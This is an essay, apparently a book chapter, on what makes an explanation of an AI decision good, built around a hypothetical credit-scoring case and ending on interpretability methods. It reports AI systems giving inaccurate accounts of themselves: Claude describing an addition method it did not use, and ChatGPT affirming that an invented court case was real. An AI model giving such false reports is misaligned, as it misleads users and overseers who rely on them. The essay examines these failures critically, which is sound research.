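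The apartment experiments show how people can understand a model without making better decisions. Participants who saw the two-factor formula could predict the model better than anyone else, but they still accepted too much of its error on the apartment with three bathrooms. To correct the error, they also had to notice that the apartment was unusual and know that a third bathroom adds little to the value of a one-bedroom home, neither of which they could learn from the formula.

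A loan officer is in the same position. From the letter's figures, she can see that Lucie's payment history lowered her score by 45 points, so she knows why the score is low but not whether it is too low. Suppose the officer also knows that Lucie missed the payments during a long illness and has since recovered, and that SmartCredit has no information about applicants' health. The figure is then useful because it shows the officer which part of the score to question. *Explanations are a Means to an End* suggests that developers design for this by first watching people make the decisions without explanations, and then choosing explanations that supply the information those people lack.

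## What makes an explanation a good answer to someone's question?

Lucie and the loan officer may both ask why SmartCredit gave a score of 550, and a reply that satisfies one of them may be useless to the other. Some philosophers account for this by treating an explanation as an answer to a question, because two people can use the same words to ask different questions. Sovrano and Vitali (2021), in *Generating User-Centred Explanations via Illocutionary Question Answering*, say that researchers in explainable AI mostly accept that explanations answer questions. Working out which question a particular person is asking is harder.

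### The parts of a why-question

In "The Pragmatics of Explanation", a chapter of *The Scientific Image*, van Fraassen (1980) divides a why-question into three parts. His example is "Why is this conductor warped?", asked about equipment in a power station. The topic is what the questioner takes for granted, here that the conductor is warped. The contrast class is the topic together with the alternatives the questioner has in mind, such as the conductor keeping its shape or a different conductor warping. The relevance relation is the kind of reason the questioner wants, such as the events that led to the warping, the background conditions that let those events cause it, or the purpose a warped conductor serves.

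A question can be written as a triple ⟨P, X, R⟩, where P is the topic, X is the contrast class and R is the relevance relation. A direct answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". It is true if P is true, the other members of X are false, and A is true. The word "because" adds only that A is the kind of reason R specifies.

The contrast is easy to overlook because people rarely state it. Someone who asks why Adam ate the apple may want to know why he didn't eat a pear, and the answer is that Eve offered him an apple. Someone else asking the same question may want to know why he didn't refuse the apple, and will want to hear his motives. *Explanation's Many Contrasts* adds the question of why Adam, rather than Satan, ate it, and calls the alternatives that did not happen "foils".

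Lucie's refusal works the same way. She scored 550, below the pass mark of 595. Suppose her neighbour Marc matches her in everything, including her late payments, except that his income is far higher. SmartCredit gave him 600, so the bank approved him.

If Lucie asks why the bank refused her rather than approving her, a good answer mentions both her late payments and her income. A clean record would have raised her score to 590, and the income of the successful applicant in her letter would have raised it to 570. Neither change would have been enough alone, but together they would have raised it to 620. If she asks why the bank refused her rather than Marc, the model and her score are the same, but the answer is her income alone. Her late payments account for most of the gap described in her letter, but Marc has them too, so they can't explain why he got a loan and she didn't.

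Lucie might also want a different kind of reason. If she asks why late payments count against applicants at all, the bank could give the cause, which is that SmartCredit learned to match human assessors who marked late payers down. It could instead give a justification, such as evidence that late payers default more often.

Some questions rest on a false assumption. Lucie's question assumes that the bank approved Marc. If the bank refused him as well, every direct answer is false, because it implies that he was approved. The bank should correct her instead. Software that responds to every request with a list of factors can't make that correction.

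Philosophers disagree about how much contrast matters in theory. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports that David-Hillel Ruben doubts that all causal explanations are contrastive, and thinks traditional theories could account for them even if they were. Contrast is useful in practice either way because, as *Explainable AI* (2017) notes, someone who knows what differs between two cases can answer a contrastive question without knowing every cause. How much work this saves depends on which case is chosen for comparison. Marc and Lucie differ in one respect, but two applicants picked at random could differ in most of SmartCredit's 100,000 inputs.

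### Explaining as an act

A correct answer may not help the person who asked understand, so the philosopher Peter Achinstein defines explaining by its aim. As Sovrano and Vitali present his view, a person who explains something intends to make it understandable by letting the audience know that what they say is a correct answer to the question. This makes explaining an illocutionary act, something a person does in speaking, like making a commitment by promising.

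Achinstein argues in *The Pragmatic Character of Explanation* that van Fraassen's theory is not genuinely pragmatic, meaning that it doesn't really depend on the people involved. On one reading of this objection, once the topic, contrast and relevance relation are fixed, the same statements answer the question whoever hears them. Achinstein thinks the hearer still matters. "Late payments" may be a full explanation for a loan officer, who can supply the rest, while Lucie needs a complete sentence.

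Achinstein's definition fits the bank better than its software, since a program that calculates Shapley values doesn't intend anyone to understand them. Sovrano and Vitali replace the intention with answering questions that the audience has not yet asked, which a program can do. They compare this to a university lecture. Students who know nothing about a subject can't ask about it, so the professor begins with an overview that answers the questions they would probably have, such as what it is and what it is for.

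### Explaining as conversation

*A conversational model of causal explanation* (Hilton, 1991) divides explaining an event into two steps. An investigator first looks for the account that is most likely to be true, and then chooses the part of it that answers the listener's question. For example, the space shuttle Challenger was destroyed in 1986 after cold weather stiffened the rubber seals in a booster rocket. Explanations that cite the seals or the weather are equally true, but someone who asks about the shuttle's design should hear about the seals, and someone who asks about the decision to launch should hear about the weather.

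Hilton's experiments suggest that people judge truth and relevance separately. Participants considered the explanation that a watch broke because a hammer hit it. When they learned that the blow was part of a routine factory test, they found the explanation less informative, less relevant and less good, but no less true. A fault in the glass now seemed more worth mentioning. In another case, a factory worker blamed his lung cancer on his workplace. When participants learned that he smoked heavily and had a family history of the disease, they doubted that the explanation was true. A test of faithfulness could detect a false explanation, but not a true one that answers the question poorly, as the hammer explanation did.

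Hilton thinks a good explanation follows the rules of conversation that Grice set out in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). Grice assumes that people in a conversation usually cooperate, and that each contributes what the purpose of the conversation requires. He groups the more specific rules, or maxims, under four headings.

| Maxim | What it asks of a speaker | An AI explanation that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
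| Quantity | Give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more | A list of 300 weights, or at the other extreme "You did not meet our criteria" |
| Quality | Say nothing that you believe is false or lack evidence for | Claude's account of carrying the 1 when it added 36 and 59 |
| Relation | Be relevant | Naming late payments as the reason why the bank refused Lucie rather than Marc |
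| Manner | Be clear, brief and orderly | "Adverse delta in REV_UTIL_6M", meaning that a card balance rose over six months |

Grice was unsure whether giving too much information breaks a maxim or merely wastes time. But he noted that it can mislead, because hearers may assume the extra information has a point. An applicant who receives 300 weights may conclude that all 300 deserve attention. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, add that explaining something people already understand may make them think they don't understand it.

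The maxims can also conflict. In one of Grice's examples, a man asked where a friend lives replies "Somewhere in the South of France". This is less than the questioner needs, but the man doesn't know the town and won't guess. A bank is in the same position if its attribution method scores payment history only as a whole. Lucie would then be right to infer from a vague letter that the bank doesn't know which payments mattered, but the letter would mislead her if the bank did know.

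### What readers infer from a true list

Grice calls an unstated message of this kind an implicature. In his best-known example, a teacher writes a reference for a former pupil who has applied for a job in philosophy. The teacher mentions only the pupil's good English and regular attendance. The reader reasons that the teacher knows the pupil's work and knows that the employer wants to hear about it, so the teacher must be reluctant to describe it. In this way, the teacher implies that the pupil is bad at philosophy.

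Such reasoning can lead a reader from true statements to a false belief. Suppose the bank sends a refusal letter to a man who scored 525, which is 95 points below the successful applicant it uses for comparison. The letter gives three reasons: late payments, a low income and a high card balance. These account for 20, 15 and 10 points of the gap, or 45 in total. The other 50 points come from forty smaller factors that the letter leaves out. The man assumes that the bank would have mentioned anything else important, so he concludes that nothing else mattered and spends two years fixing the three problems. Every statement in the letter was true, but as Grice points out, a true statement can have a false implicature.

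Grice also describes how a speaker can cancel such an implicature by adding a clause. The bank could add that these are the three largest of 43 factors and account for less than half of the gap. The phrase "principal reasons" in the US rules suggests that there are other reasons, but doesn't indicate how much they matter. An applicant who knew that the bank's software lists three factors for everyone would not be misled either, because he wouldn't read anything about his own case into the length of the list.

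Readers also draw subtler conclusions from explanations. In *Inference From Explanation*, Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg give the example of Suzy, who must pass both anatomy and physiology to get into medical school. She knows one subject well and the other badly. When she says "I got into med school because I passed anatomy", people tend to think anatomy was her weak subject.

In their first experiment, 154 people judged scenes of this kind. In one version, two balls each had to get past a blocker, and one was much more likely to succeed than the other. Both succeeded, and a third ball then went through a gate. In the other version, two employees entered an office, one against instructions, and set off an alarm. When both causes were necessary, 89% of participants chose the unusual or forbidden one as the better explanation, compared with 32% when either cause would have been enough.

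Participants then read an explanation that someone else had chosen and had to work out which cause was unusual. They answered on a scale where 100 meant they were certain the explanation named the unusual cause and the midpoint meant they were unsure. The average was 85 when both causes were necessary and 41 when either would have been enough. People therefore seem to interpret an explanation by considering what they would have said themselves.

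A second experiment found that people can also reason in the other direction, from the kind of cause named to whether both causes were necessary. Bayes' rule, which Kirfel and colleagues use to describe this inference, shows how strong it should be. If a listener starts out thinking the two possibilities equally likely and hears the unusual cause named, then

P(both necessary | unusual cause named) = 0.89 / (0.89 + 0.32) ≈ 0.74

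This could mislead Lucie. Either her late payments or her income would have been enough to keep her below 595. If the bank's letter mentioned only the late payments, which are presumably less common than a low income, she would tend to infer that both problems were necessary for the refusal. She would then expect a clean record to get her the loan, although it would bring her only to 590. Participants in these experiments had to choose between two short explanations, and none of them read a refusal letter, so this prediction needs its own test. In *Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation*, Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard have since developed a mathematical account of explanation from principles of conversation. It reproduces some of the known effects of unusual causes on people's judgements.

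### Miller's review

Most researchers in explainable AI came to these ideas through a review by the computer scientist Tim Miller, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017). According to *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), it covered more than 250 papers in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. Miller thought that most people working on AI were unaware of its main findings:

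- Explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened rather than another.
- Explanations are selected. People rarely expect a complete list of causes, and their choice of which ones to mention is biased.
- Explanations are social. They pass on knowledge in a conversation or other interaction, and depend on what the explainer thinks the other person believes.
- Probabilities matter less than causes. A statistical generalisation is unsatisfying unless something explains why it holds.

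The last finding implies that Lucie would not be satisfied if a bank told her it refuses 80% of applicants like her, even if the figure were correct. She would want to know why it refuses them.

The review is good evidence about what people expect from an explanation, but weaker evidence about what helps them understand an AI system, because it draws on how people explain things to each other. People might prefer short, contrastive explanations and still learn more from longer ones.

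### Tests with AI explanations

Sovrano and Vitali tested their version of Achinstein's theory on more than 60 people, using one system that approved credit and another that predicted heart disease. They compared three ways of presenting explanations. A static page gave users a large amount of complex information at once. An interactive version organised the material to answer "how" and "why" questions. The third version also answered "what" and other questions in advance, and let users ask their own.

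They report that answering more questions can make explanations significantly more effective (p < 0.05), and that satisfaction rose along with effectiveness. This supports the general idea, but the static page, which they named the "Overwhelming Static Explainer", was a weak baseline. The third version also differed from the second in two ways, so comparing them can't show whether users benefited from the answers prepared in advance or from asking their own questions.

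*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tests contrast more directly. It uses the decision-maker's likely reasoning as the foil. If a doctor would probably have chosen treatment Q and the AI recommends P, the explanation covers why P is better than Q. According to the title, these explanations can improve people's own decision-making. This result is valuable, but it concerns what people learned about the task. A doctor could get better at choosing treatments without getting better at predicting or assessing the AI.

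The same paper warns against confusing contrastive explanations with counterfactual ones. The difference is slight when there are only two possible outcomes, such as approval and refusal, but when a doctor is choosing among several treatments, a counterfactual may lead to a treatment the doctor never considered. This could be one reason counterfactuals did not improve decisions on average in Haag's meta-analysis, though many of those studies involved only two options.

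Neither experiment isolates the effect of selection. A researcher could do this by giving participants true explanations of the same refusal that differ only in how many causes they mention, then asking what else affected the score. The answers would show how many causes an explanation must mention to avoid misleading people about what it leaves out, and whether people can still use an explanation that long.

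### Tailoring and manipulation

Explainers who are allowed to choose what to leave out can omit whatever embarrasses them. Asking why one thing happened rather than another makes this easy, because the answer omits any cause the two cases share. In an example from Hilton that involves no concealment, the war between the United States and Japan was a necessary condition for dropping the atomic bomb, but it doesn't explain why the United States used the bomb rather than conventional weapons, since the war was there in either case.

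A bank could use the same logic to hide a questionable rule. Suppose SmartCredit takes 30 points off every applicant from Lucie's district, where Marc and the successful applicant in her letter also live. The penalty won't appear in a comparison with either of them because it lowered all three scores equally. Without the penalty, a clean payment record would have been enough to get Lucie her loan. Her letter is accurate, brief and relevant to the question it answers, but it leaves out the penalty, which is what she would most want to challenge.

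Van Fraassen's theory doesn't rule this out. In his account, context determines what counts as relevant. He would even allow witches' spells as an answer about the warped conductor, and judge only later whether the answer is good. The philosophers Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that he has no adequate way to restrict what can count as relevant. A bank with the same freedom could declare that only an applicant's financial behaviour is relevant, and never mention the district.

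Defenders of tailoring can reply that explainers should select only from what is true. In Hilton's model, the explainer establishes the cause before fitting it to the listener. Achinstein allows for "instructions", rules about what an acceptable answer must contain, and Sovrano and Vitali note that the law could supply them. But a rule that every statement must be true would permit both the three-factor letter and the one that hides the district penalty. It would also forbid harmless simplifications, which Zhou and Danks think can help people. A better rule would cover what readers are likely to infer, and would forbid any omission or simplification that leads them to act against their own interests. A lender could test a letter by asking volunteers what they think it rules out.

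The audience can also ask further questions. If Lucie asked why the bank refused her and not a similar applicant from across the river, the penalty would appear in the answer. People already do this in ordinary conversation. *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) analysed 398 explanation dialogues from sources such as interviews, chatbot conversations and court transcripts, and found that people move back and forth between listening to an explanation and arguing with it.

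A right to ask helps only people who know what to ask about, and Lucie's letter gives her no reason to think about her district. The bank could give her a reason by telling her, "We compared you with a successful applicant from your district." An auditor who can compare applicants from all districts could find the penalty without that hint.

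## What gives a model's outputs and internal states their meaning?

An auditor who compares SmartCredit's scores across districts assumes that the scores are about how likely people are to repay a loan. Lucie could reasonably ask what makes this assumption true.

The code of some programs shows what their outputs mean. Cappelen and Dever describe a short program that divides 5,009 by every whole number from 2 to 5,008, finds no exact divisor, and prints "5009 is a prime number". Anyone who can read the code can see why this output is about prime numbers, because a prime number is one with no such divisor. SmartCredit's 150,000 weights don't show what its outputs mean in this way. Cappelen and Dever conclude that the weights are the wrong place to look for meaning. They prefer externalism, the view that what a word or internal state means depends partly on things outside the speaker or system.

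### Twin Earth

The best-known argument for externalism is a thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. He imagines a distant planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that its rivers and lakes are filled with another chemical, XYZ, which looks and tastes the same as H₂O and which the people there call "water". In 1750, nobody on either planet knows enough chemistry to tell the two liquids apart. Oscar lives on Earth and has a double on Twin Earth with the same thoughts, feelings and beliefs. When Oscar says "water" he is talking about H₂O, but his double is talking about XYZ. If a traveller brought Oscar a glass of XYZ and he called it water, he would be wrong, although he couldn't know it. The two men's minds are alike, so the difference in meaning must come from their surroundings.

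Other people are part of those surroundings. Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because some people in his community could tell the trees apart. This division of linguistic labour, as he called it, lets most people talk about gold or porcini mushrooms without being able to identify them.

Some philosophers still defend a sense in which meanings are in the head, so the philosopher Sarah Sawyer slightly exaggerates when she says in the New Statesman (2025) that "We're all externalists now". Twin Earth shows only that what is inside a speaker does not settle meaning by itself, so it may still contribute.

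### Training as a source of meaning

Cappelen and Dever compare looking for meaning inside a network to looking for a banknote's value in its fibres. A banknote is valuable because of how people treat it. To explain where meaning comes from in SmartCredit's case, they adapt the philosopher Saul Kripke's theory of names. Parents name a baby and talk about him to their friends, who talk about him to others. Years later, someone who has only overheard the name "Richard Feynman" can use it to talk about Feynman, even if they know almost nothing about him. The name refers to him because his parents gave it to him and each later speaker intended to use it as the previous one did.

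SmartCredit never named anything and has no intentions, so the theory doesn't apply to it directly. Cappelen and Dever propose that training takes the place of the naming ceremony. For this argument, they imagine past cases labeled "high risk" and "low risk" instead of given numerical scores. After enough rounds of training, the outputs are about high risk because the programmers trained the network with that property as the standard.

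They call this a starting point, because the details affect what the outputs mean. Suppose a programmer mislabels three reliable borrowers, A, B and C, as high risk. The network may then have learned about high risk, or about the odd property of either being high risk or being one of those three people. If she also adds imaginary borrowers, their labels record only her opinion, because nobody can check whether an imaginary person would have defaulted.

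Lucie has a similar problem, because SmartCredit learned to match scores given by human assessors. Her 550 could be an estimate of how likely she is to repay, or of the score an assessor would have given her. If the assessors were prejudiced against her district, 550 could be close to the score they would have given her but badly wrong about how likely she is to repay.

The formula that grades the outputs during training may matter too. Suppose a network gives a 1% probability that a borrower is high risk, and the borrower is in fact high risk. Two common formulas penalise this error as follows, with the logarithm in base 10:

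Brier score: (1 − 0.01)² ≈ 0.98

Log-loss: −log(0.01) = 2

If the network had output 0.1%, the penalties would be about 0.998 and 3. The more confident error raises the Brier penalty by less than 2% and the log-loss penalty by 50%, so training with log-loss discourages confident errors more strongly. Cappelen and Dever imagine that SmartCredit often makes such errors about bitcoin speculators. Depending on which formula the theory of meaning uses, SmartCredit's warning might mean "high risk" or "a bitcoin speculator, or else high risk". Cappelen and Dever would choose whichever theory lets the system's users learn the most from it. Which theory that is can depend on how many speculators apply and whether the bank lends to them.

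On this account, the same output from the same network could mean different things at two banks with different lending policies. An externalist can accept that, but an applicant would find it hard to learn what her score means. She would need to know how the bank trained the system and what it uses the score for.

The account is less settled for systems that keep learning. Cappelen and Dever describe a cancer detector that adjusts its categories until its outputs often differ from its original labels. The detector may have become better than doctors at finding cancer, found a category that is medically more useful than cancer, or drifted into tracking some irrelevant feature of the blood. The original training is the same in all three cases, so a doctor can't use it to determine which has happened.

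### Meaning as use

Meaning might also lie outside the head in what people do with words. Wittgenstein (1953) says in *Philosophical Investigations* that for "a large class of cases", though not all, the meaning of a word is its use in the language. He imagines a builder who calls out "slab" or "beam" and an assistant who shows that he understands by bringing the right stone. Wittgenstein calls an activity like this, together with its words, a language game.

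Pointing at something can't replace this kind of practice. If someone points to two nuts and says "That is called two", a learner might take "two" as the name of those particular nuts. The learner's later use of the word shows how they understood the definition.

Wittgenstein then asks whether a word could have a meaning that only one person can check. A man decides to write "S" in his diary whenever he has a certain sensation. He can't define "S" using other words, so he concentrates on the sensation and tries to memorize its connection to "S". The next day he has a sensation and writes "S" again. If he has misremembered, he has no way to find out, because his only test is whether the sensation seems the same. Wittgenstein concludes that "whatever is going to seem right to me is right", so it makes no sense to call the entry correct. Checking one memory against another doesn't help if neither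 can be tested. Wittgenstein compares this to buying several copies of the same morning newspaper to make sure its reports are true.

If the man discovers that his blood pressure rises whenever he writes "S", he can use the sign to tell when it is rising. But it then no longer matters whether he has identified the sensation correctly, since the sign would be just as useful if he regularly got it wrong.

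Philosophers disagree about what this argument is and whether it works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* says that many commentators have built views from single remarks, and that these views have little connection with the original. In *Wittgenstein's Private Language Arguments*, Garrett concludes that the diary argument is not cogent.

The example is useful for thinking about AI even if Garrett is right. The neuron Lucie pointed to, whose output began with 13,483, is not private, because anyone with access to SmartCredit can record when that number is high. But suppose a researcher looks at a few cases and labels the neuron "unstable income". If her only evidence is that the label seems to fit, she is in much the same position as the man with the diary. She needs something like the blood pressure reading, such as a test of whether the number rises for new applicants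 whose income varies.

In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) applies the idea of language games to language models. He argues that when people talk with a model, only the people judge whether its words are correct and can answer for the consequences. He thinks more capable models would not change this, because taking responsibility requires a position in a social practice as well as an ability. He leaves open whether future institutions could give an AI system such a position.

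Cappelen and Dever, by contrast, want to show that SmartCredit itself can say that Lucie is high risk. The difference matters if a chatbot tells her why the bank refused her. On Fenoglio's view, the chatbot can't commit itself to those reasons, so somebody at the bank has to take responsibility for them. That seems a sensible rule on either view, though it doesn't make the reasons faithful.

### Rabbits, wolves and snow

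The philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine imagined a linguist who hears an unknown language. A speaker points to a rabbit and says "gavagai". The word could refer to the rabbit, its ears, its whiskers or an animal in that position, as Demichelis explains in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2024). Philosophers call this the inscrutability of reference.

Demichelis thinks the same problem arises for networks trained on examples. In one well-known case, every photo of a wolf in an image classifier's training data had snow in it, and the classifier came to treat snowy landscapes as wolves. Nothing in the examples indicated whether the label was for wolves or for snow.

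People can resolve this ambiguity by showing the classifier a wolf on grass and a husky in snow and seeing which one it labels "wolf". The linguist could similarly wait for a rabbit with its ears hidden. Quine also had harder cases in mind. Anyone who points to a rabbit is also pointing to connected rabbit parts, and no further pointing will distinguish the two. But this remaining doubt has little practical importance for AI. A park ranger may need to know whether a camera responds to wolves or to snow, but not whether it responds to wolves or to connected wolf parts.

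The wolf classifier also raises a difficulty for externalists. If the programmers' intentions fix the label's meaning, the label means "wolf" and the classifier is often wrong. If the meaning is whatever the labelled photos had in common, the label could just as well mean "snow". A theory of meaning supplies only what the label is supposed to mean, but the ranger also needs to know what the classifier responds to.

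### Cappelen and Dever's argument

At the end of their book, Cappelen and Dever use externalism to criticise attempts to explain AI systems by studying their internal structure. Their argument has four premises:

1. Reasons have content. A reason for refusing Lucie must say something, for example that she has missed payments.
2. One must know what a system said before asking why it said it.
3. A system's history and surroundings fix its content, and content can't be found in its computational structure.
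4. People have always explained and justified their decisions without knowing anything about the neurons in their brains.

They conclude that explaining an AI system by investigating its network's structure "is bound to fail".

Their wording is more cautious than this phrase suggests. From the fourth premise they infer that explanation doesn't require knowledge of internal structure, and then call it "exceedingly tempting" to conclude that such knowledge is also irrelevant. The argument against studying structure depends on that second conclusion. They also admit that they haven't given Lucie a way to get a justification from SmartCredit. They offer a first step, an account of how SmartCredit could say anything that needs justifying.

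The first premise is controversial, as they acknowledge, because some philosophers think reasons are facts. On that view, the reason for refusing Lucie would be the missed payments themselves, which have no content. The third premise is stronger than their own theory supports. Earlier in the book, they write that a person's internal state may partly determine content, with the environment and society determining the rest.

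### Unnecessary or irrelevant?

The fourth premise establishes at most that people can give some explanations without looking inside a network. Looking inside could still help, just as X-rays help doctors diagnose broken bones even though doctors diagnosed them for centuries without X-rays.

Some questions about a network can also be answered without a theory of content. To find out whether a clean payment record would change Lucie's score, the bank can run SmartCredit again with one and read the new score, 590. The bank must already know that one input stands for payments and that the output is a credit score, as Cappelen and Dever could reply, but it knows this from its own records. It doesn't have to decide whether Kripke's theory or another explains why the output is a credit score.

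Premise 4 is also ambiguous. People give explanations that satisfy other people, but these are often wrong. In experiments that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and said which was best. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position as a reason. If AI systems explained themselves only as well as people do, their users would get many plausible but false explanations.

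Cappelen and Dever could answer that the psychologists found the error by varying the situation and watching what people did, without examining anyone's brain. Researchers can test an AI system the same way, and this works well when the stated reason and the real one would lead to different behaviour. It works less well for Claude's account of adding 36 and 59, because carrying the 1 and the method that Anthropic's researchers traced both give 95. The researchers had to look inside the model to find evidence that its account was wrong.

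Cappelen and Dever observe in a footnote that two networks trained on the same data can treat new cases differently, because training involves some chance. This raises a further problem for their theory. Suppose a bank trains two copies of SmartCredit on the same records and for the same purpose, and one refuses Lucie while the other accepts her. By their theory, the two scores should mean the same thing, because the labels and the bank's purposes are the same. But the two networks differ in their weights, which must be the cause of the disagreement.

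The conclusion is more plausible for reasons that justify an action than for reasons that lead someone to take it, a distinction Cappelen and Dever draw. Child obesity might justify a tax on sugary drinks, but a government might introduce the tax because many legislators own shares in companies that sell bottled water. Cappelen and Dever think Lucie is entitled to a justification. No fact about the size of a weight can justify refusing her a loan, so they seem to be right on this point. But if the bank says it refused her because of her late payments, she will also want to know whether they really lowered her score. Finding that out can mean examining the network's structure, just as finding out whether the legislators cared about obesity means investigating what moved them.

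### Are the outputs only evidence?

All of this assumes that an AI system's outputs mean something. Cappelen and Dever invent a software developer, Alfred, who considers it loose and unnecessary to talk as if they do. He says that when a skin-cancer program prints "Malignancy chance = 73%", only the doctor who passes on the result or the programmer who wrote the message is really saying anything.

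They reply that the programmer's choices don't determine what the program is for. If a mischievous programmer made it print "Subject is guilty of second degree murder" instead, nobody would call it legal software. Alfred himself points out that all of its training was medical.

Alfred could take a better position, which the book calls the "No-Content-Just-Evidence" view. Suppose a program in a car makes a red light blink when the camera detects a stop sign. As long as the light is reliable, the driver can treat it as evidence of a stop sign, just as a doctor treats a rash as evidence of measles without thinking that the rash has any content.

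Cappelen and Dever doubt that we are entitled to call a stop-sign detector reliable. Training ensures only that the network responds to some property, which they call S, that most of the training photos of stop signs have and most of the others lack. S may be a complicated relation among pixels that no human language has a word for, and it may merely coincide with stop signs in the training photos. A few pieces of coloured tape, or changes to pixels that the human eye can't detect, can make an image classifier fail on objects that people still recognise easily, which is evidence that S and stop signs do not always occur together. Cappelen and Dever suspect that a philosopher who could say when such a detector counts as reliable would have come close to a theory of content, so the two approaches might merge.

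This is a fair warning against trusting a detector just because it did well in training, but engineers can test it on new photos. If it gets 990 out of 1,000 randomly chosen road scenes right, that is good evidence that it will do well on similar scenes, even if nobody knows what S is. The result is poor evidence of how it will do on roads in another country or on signs that someone has deliberately altered.

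A theory of content doesn't remove this weakness. Even if the blinking light means "stop sign" because the programmers trained the network on stop signs, the network still responds to S, and a strip of tape will still fool it. Calling the result a mistake doesn't make it less likely. To predict the mistakes, engineers would have to learn more about S by testing many altered photos or examining the network. The example therefore counts against the claim that studying a network's structure is bound to fail.

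The idea of content is more useful when people want to challenge a decision. Lucie can call her score wrong only if it is supposed to measure something. If the score is only evidence, as a rash is evidence of illness, it can't be mistaken. A defender of the evidence view can answer that the bank makes the claim when it uses the score to call her a poor risk, so she can challenge the bank whether or not SmartCredit's output has content.

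### Does language make full explanation impossible?

Demichelis reaches a pessimistic conclusion from many of the same ideas. He reserves the word "explainability" for a completely unambiguous account of a system, as in mathematics. He calls anything less "interpretability" and argues that this is the most anyone can achieve with a deep network.

His first reason is that an explanation has to leave things out. In a story by Jorge Luis Borges, mapmakers produce a map as large as their empire, and later generations find it useless. An explanation that contained everything in the network would be useless in the same way.

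The second reason comes from Wittgenstein. A rule for using the word "cat" would itself contain words, and people would need further rules to apply those. This chain never ends, so in practice people must learn words from examples and from using them. Demichelis thinks deep learning succeeded because it also works from examples, after programmers had failed to write down enough rules. He concludes that asking for the rule a network uses to call one animal a cat and another a dog "seems doomed to failure".

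He thinks it would be unacceptable not to try to interpret these systems, since they can discriminate against people, and he warns that theoretical doubts can serve as an excuse for laziness or bad faith. Attribution methods can estimate which inputs mattered, and studying the training data is useful, although never sufficient. He also recommends involving the people a system affects, who may spot problems that its developers miss.

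The argument may prove too much. If it rules out explaining how a network uses "cat", it also rules out explaining how people use the word, yet parents explain words to their children every day. Demichelis accepts part of this, writing that "our use of language is a black box". He could also reply that the parents are only interpreting, in his sense. But then he has shown only that no account can be free of all ambiguity, and few people need an account like that.

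Wittgenstein set a lower standard. For him, an explanation serves to prevent a misunderstanding that would otherwise occur, and doesn't have to rule out every misunderstanding someone could imagine. A traveller could in theory wonder which end of a signpost to follow, but most don't, and the signpost is in order if it normally does its job. An inexact instruction such as "Stand roughly here" can also be perfectly good.

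What makes a use of a word correct is also a different question from what caused it. Wittgenstein's remarks about rules concern the first question. Why a network labelled a particular photo "cat" is a causal question, and the calculation that produced the label exists whether or not anybody can state a rule for using the word. An engineer can change a neuron's output, rerun the rest of the calculation and see whether the decision changes, although Demichelis says it makes no sense to ask what influence a given neuron had on a decision.

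A network's calculation follows exact rules, but there may be no short rule in words that people understand. Wittgenstein notes that "the rule by which he proceeds" can mean several things, including a rule the person looks up, a rule he gives when someone asks, and a hypothesis that satisfactorily describes what he does. Researchers have to investigate a network to learn whether it has a rule of the last kind. They may find one that covers most cases, or no clear rule at all.

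## Can an explanation be built from a model's features and circuits?

When Lucie asked what the figure 13,483 meant, her bank replied that one neuron's output means nothing by itself. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study the computations inside neural networks, partly agree. They look for features, which are directions or patterns in a model's activations that seem to stand for something, such as a topic. They then trace how features affect one another and the output, and call the result a circuit. Someone has to describe features and circuits in words before anyone can read them, and most of the difficulties arise in that step.

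### Why look inside at all?

Asking a language model for its reasons is much easier than studying its activations, but Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that the reply doesn't explain the model. Like Herrewijnen and colleagues, Sarkar holds that a model produces its reasons by the same process as its answer, and that process can't inspect the training data, weights or activations behind the answer. Asking for the answer and reasons in one prompt may change the answer, but the reasons still have no connection to the mechanism. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they describe.

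People can be harmed by taking a model's answers at face value. New York lawyers once filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had tried to check by asking ChatGPT whether a decision was real, and it replied that the decision was real and could be found in legal databases.

Sarkar goes too far in calling it theoretically impossible for a self-explanation to reflect the process. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) explains that attention layers in language models move information between positions in a text. A model writing its reasons can therefore draw on activations from its answer, and experiments can test whether it reports them accurately. Claude's account of carrying the 1 was evidently inaccurate. But Sarkar's practical point still holds, because a reader who has only the model's own account can't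 tell whether it describes something that happened. Some of the missing evidence can come from the model's behaviour. LIME, which Sarkar includes among properly grounded explanations, only compares inputs with outputs. For a case like Claude's addition, though, the evidence has to come from inside the model.

### From activations to a circuit

Researchers begin by running a model on a large amount of text and saving its activations, which are long lists of numbers, for each token. A token is a word or a piece of one.

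Next they look for features. Single neurons make poor units because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate these concepts. It learns a large set of directions, d₁ to dₙ, and rebuilds each list of activations, x, from a few of them (leaving aside a constant term):

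x̂ = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Each direction is a feature, and each a, which is zero or positive, is how active that feature is on the token. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)

The first part penalises errors in the rebuilt list. The second penalises activity, so that most features are inactive on most tokens. λ sets the balance between the two. Neither part measures whether a feature means anything to a person. Researchers only hope that directions that are rarely needed, but useful when they are, will match something a person could name.

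The third step is to label the features. There may be millions of them, so a language model usually does this. It reads passages on which a feature is active and writes a description, such as "references to coffee". A language model then uses the description to predict where the feature will be active in other passages, and the correlation between predicted and actual activity is the feature's interpretability score. This is a simulation test of a single feature, with a language model as the reader. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human labels more reliable.

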